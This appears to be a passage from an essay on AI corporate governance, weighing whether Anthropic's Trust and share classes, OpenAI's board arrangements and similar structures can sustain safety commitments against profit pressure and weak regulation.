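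In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tallarita in November 2026 about Anthropic's share offering. They treated the company's PBC status, its Trust and its share classes as an experiment, and discussed what could make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives. Anthropic has met half of that standard, because its share classes constrain outside investors far more than the founders who run the company.

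Guardians of a mission may also do harm. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the independent board meant to protect the ice cream maker's social mission after Unilever bought the company hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a way to get rid of the Trust. Agreements with public officials can weaken too. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement.

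The main reply to Tallarita is that private bodies can act while lawmakers are still drafting. Amodei welcomes policymakers' growing interest in AI but worries that their first steps are at least a year behind the technology. OpenAI's safety committee had delayed two models by May 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November without waiting for Congress. A board can also respond to a danger that no statute covers. Tallarita partly agrees, since he wrote that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", but he objects to relying on it for longer.

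Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, has spent much of his career on what boards can do. Strine (2025) also stresses that outside regulation of AI will remain important and warns that it is dangerous to let corporations undermine it. Anthropic gave critics an example in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act of the time and said it arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was. Boards could require executives to show them such drafts before sending them to lawmakers. At Anthropic, this would give the Trust's directors a say in rules that may later bind the company.
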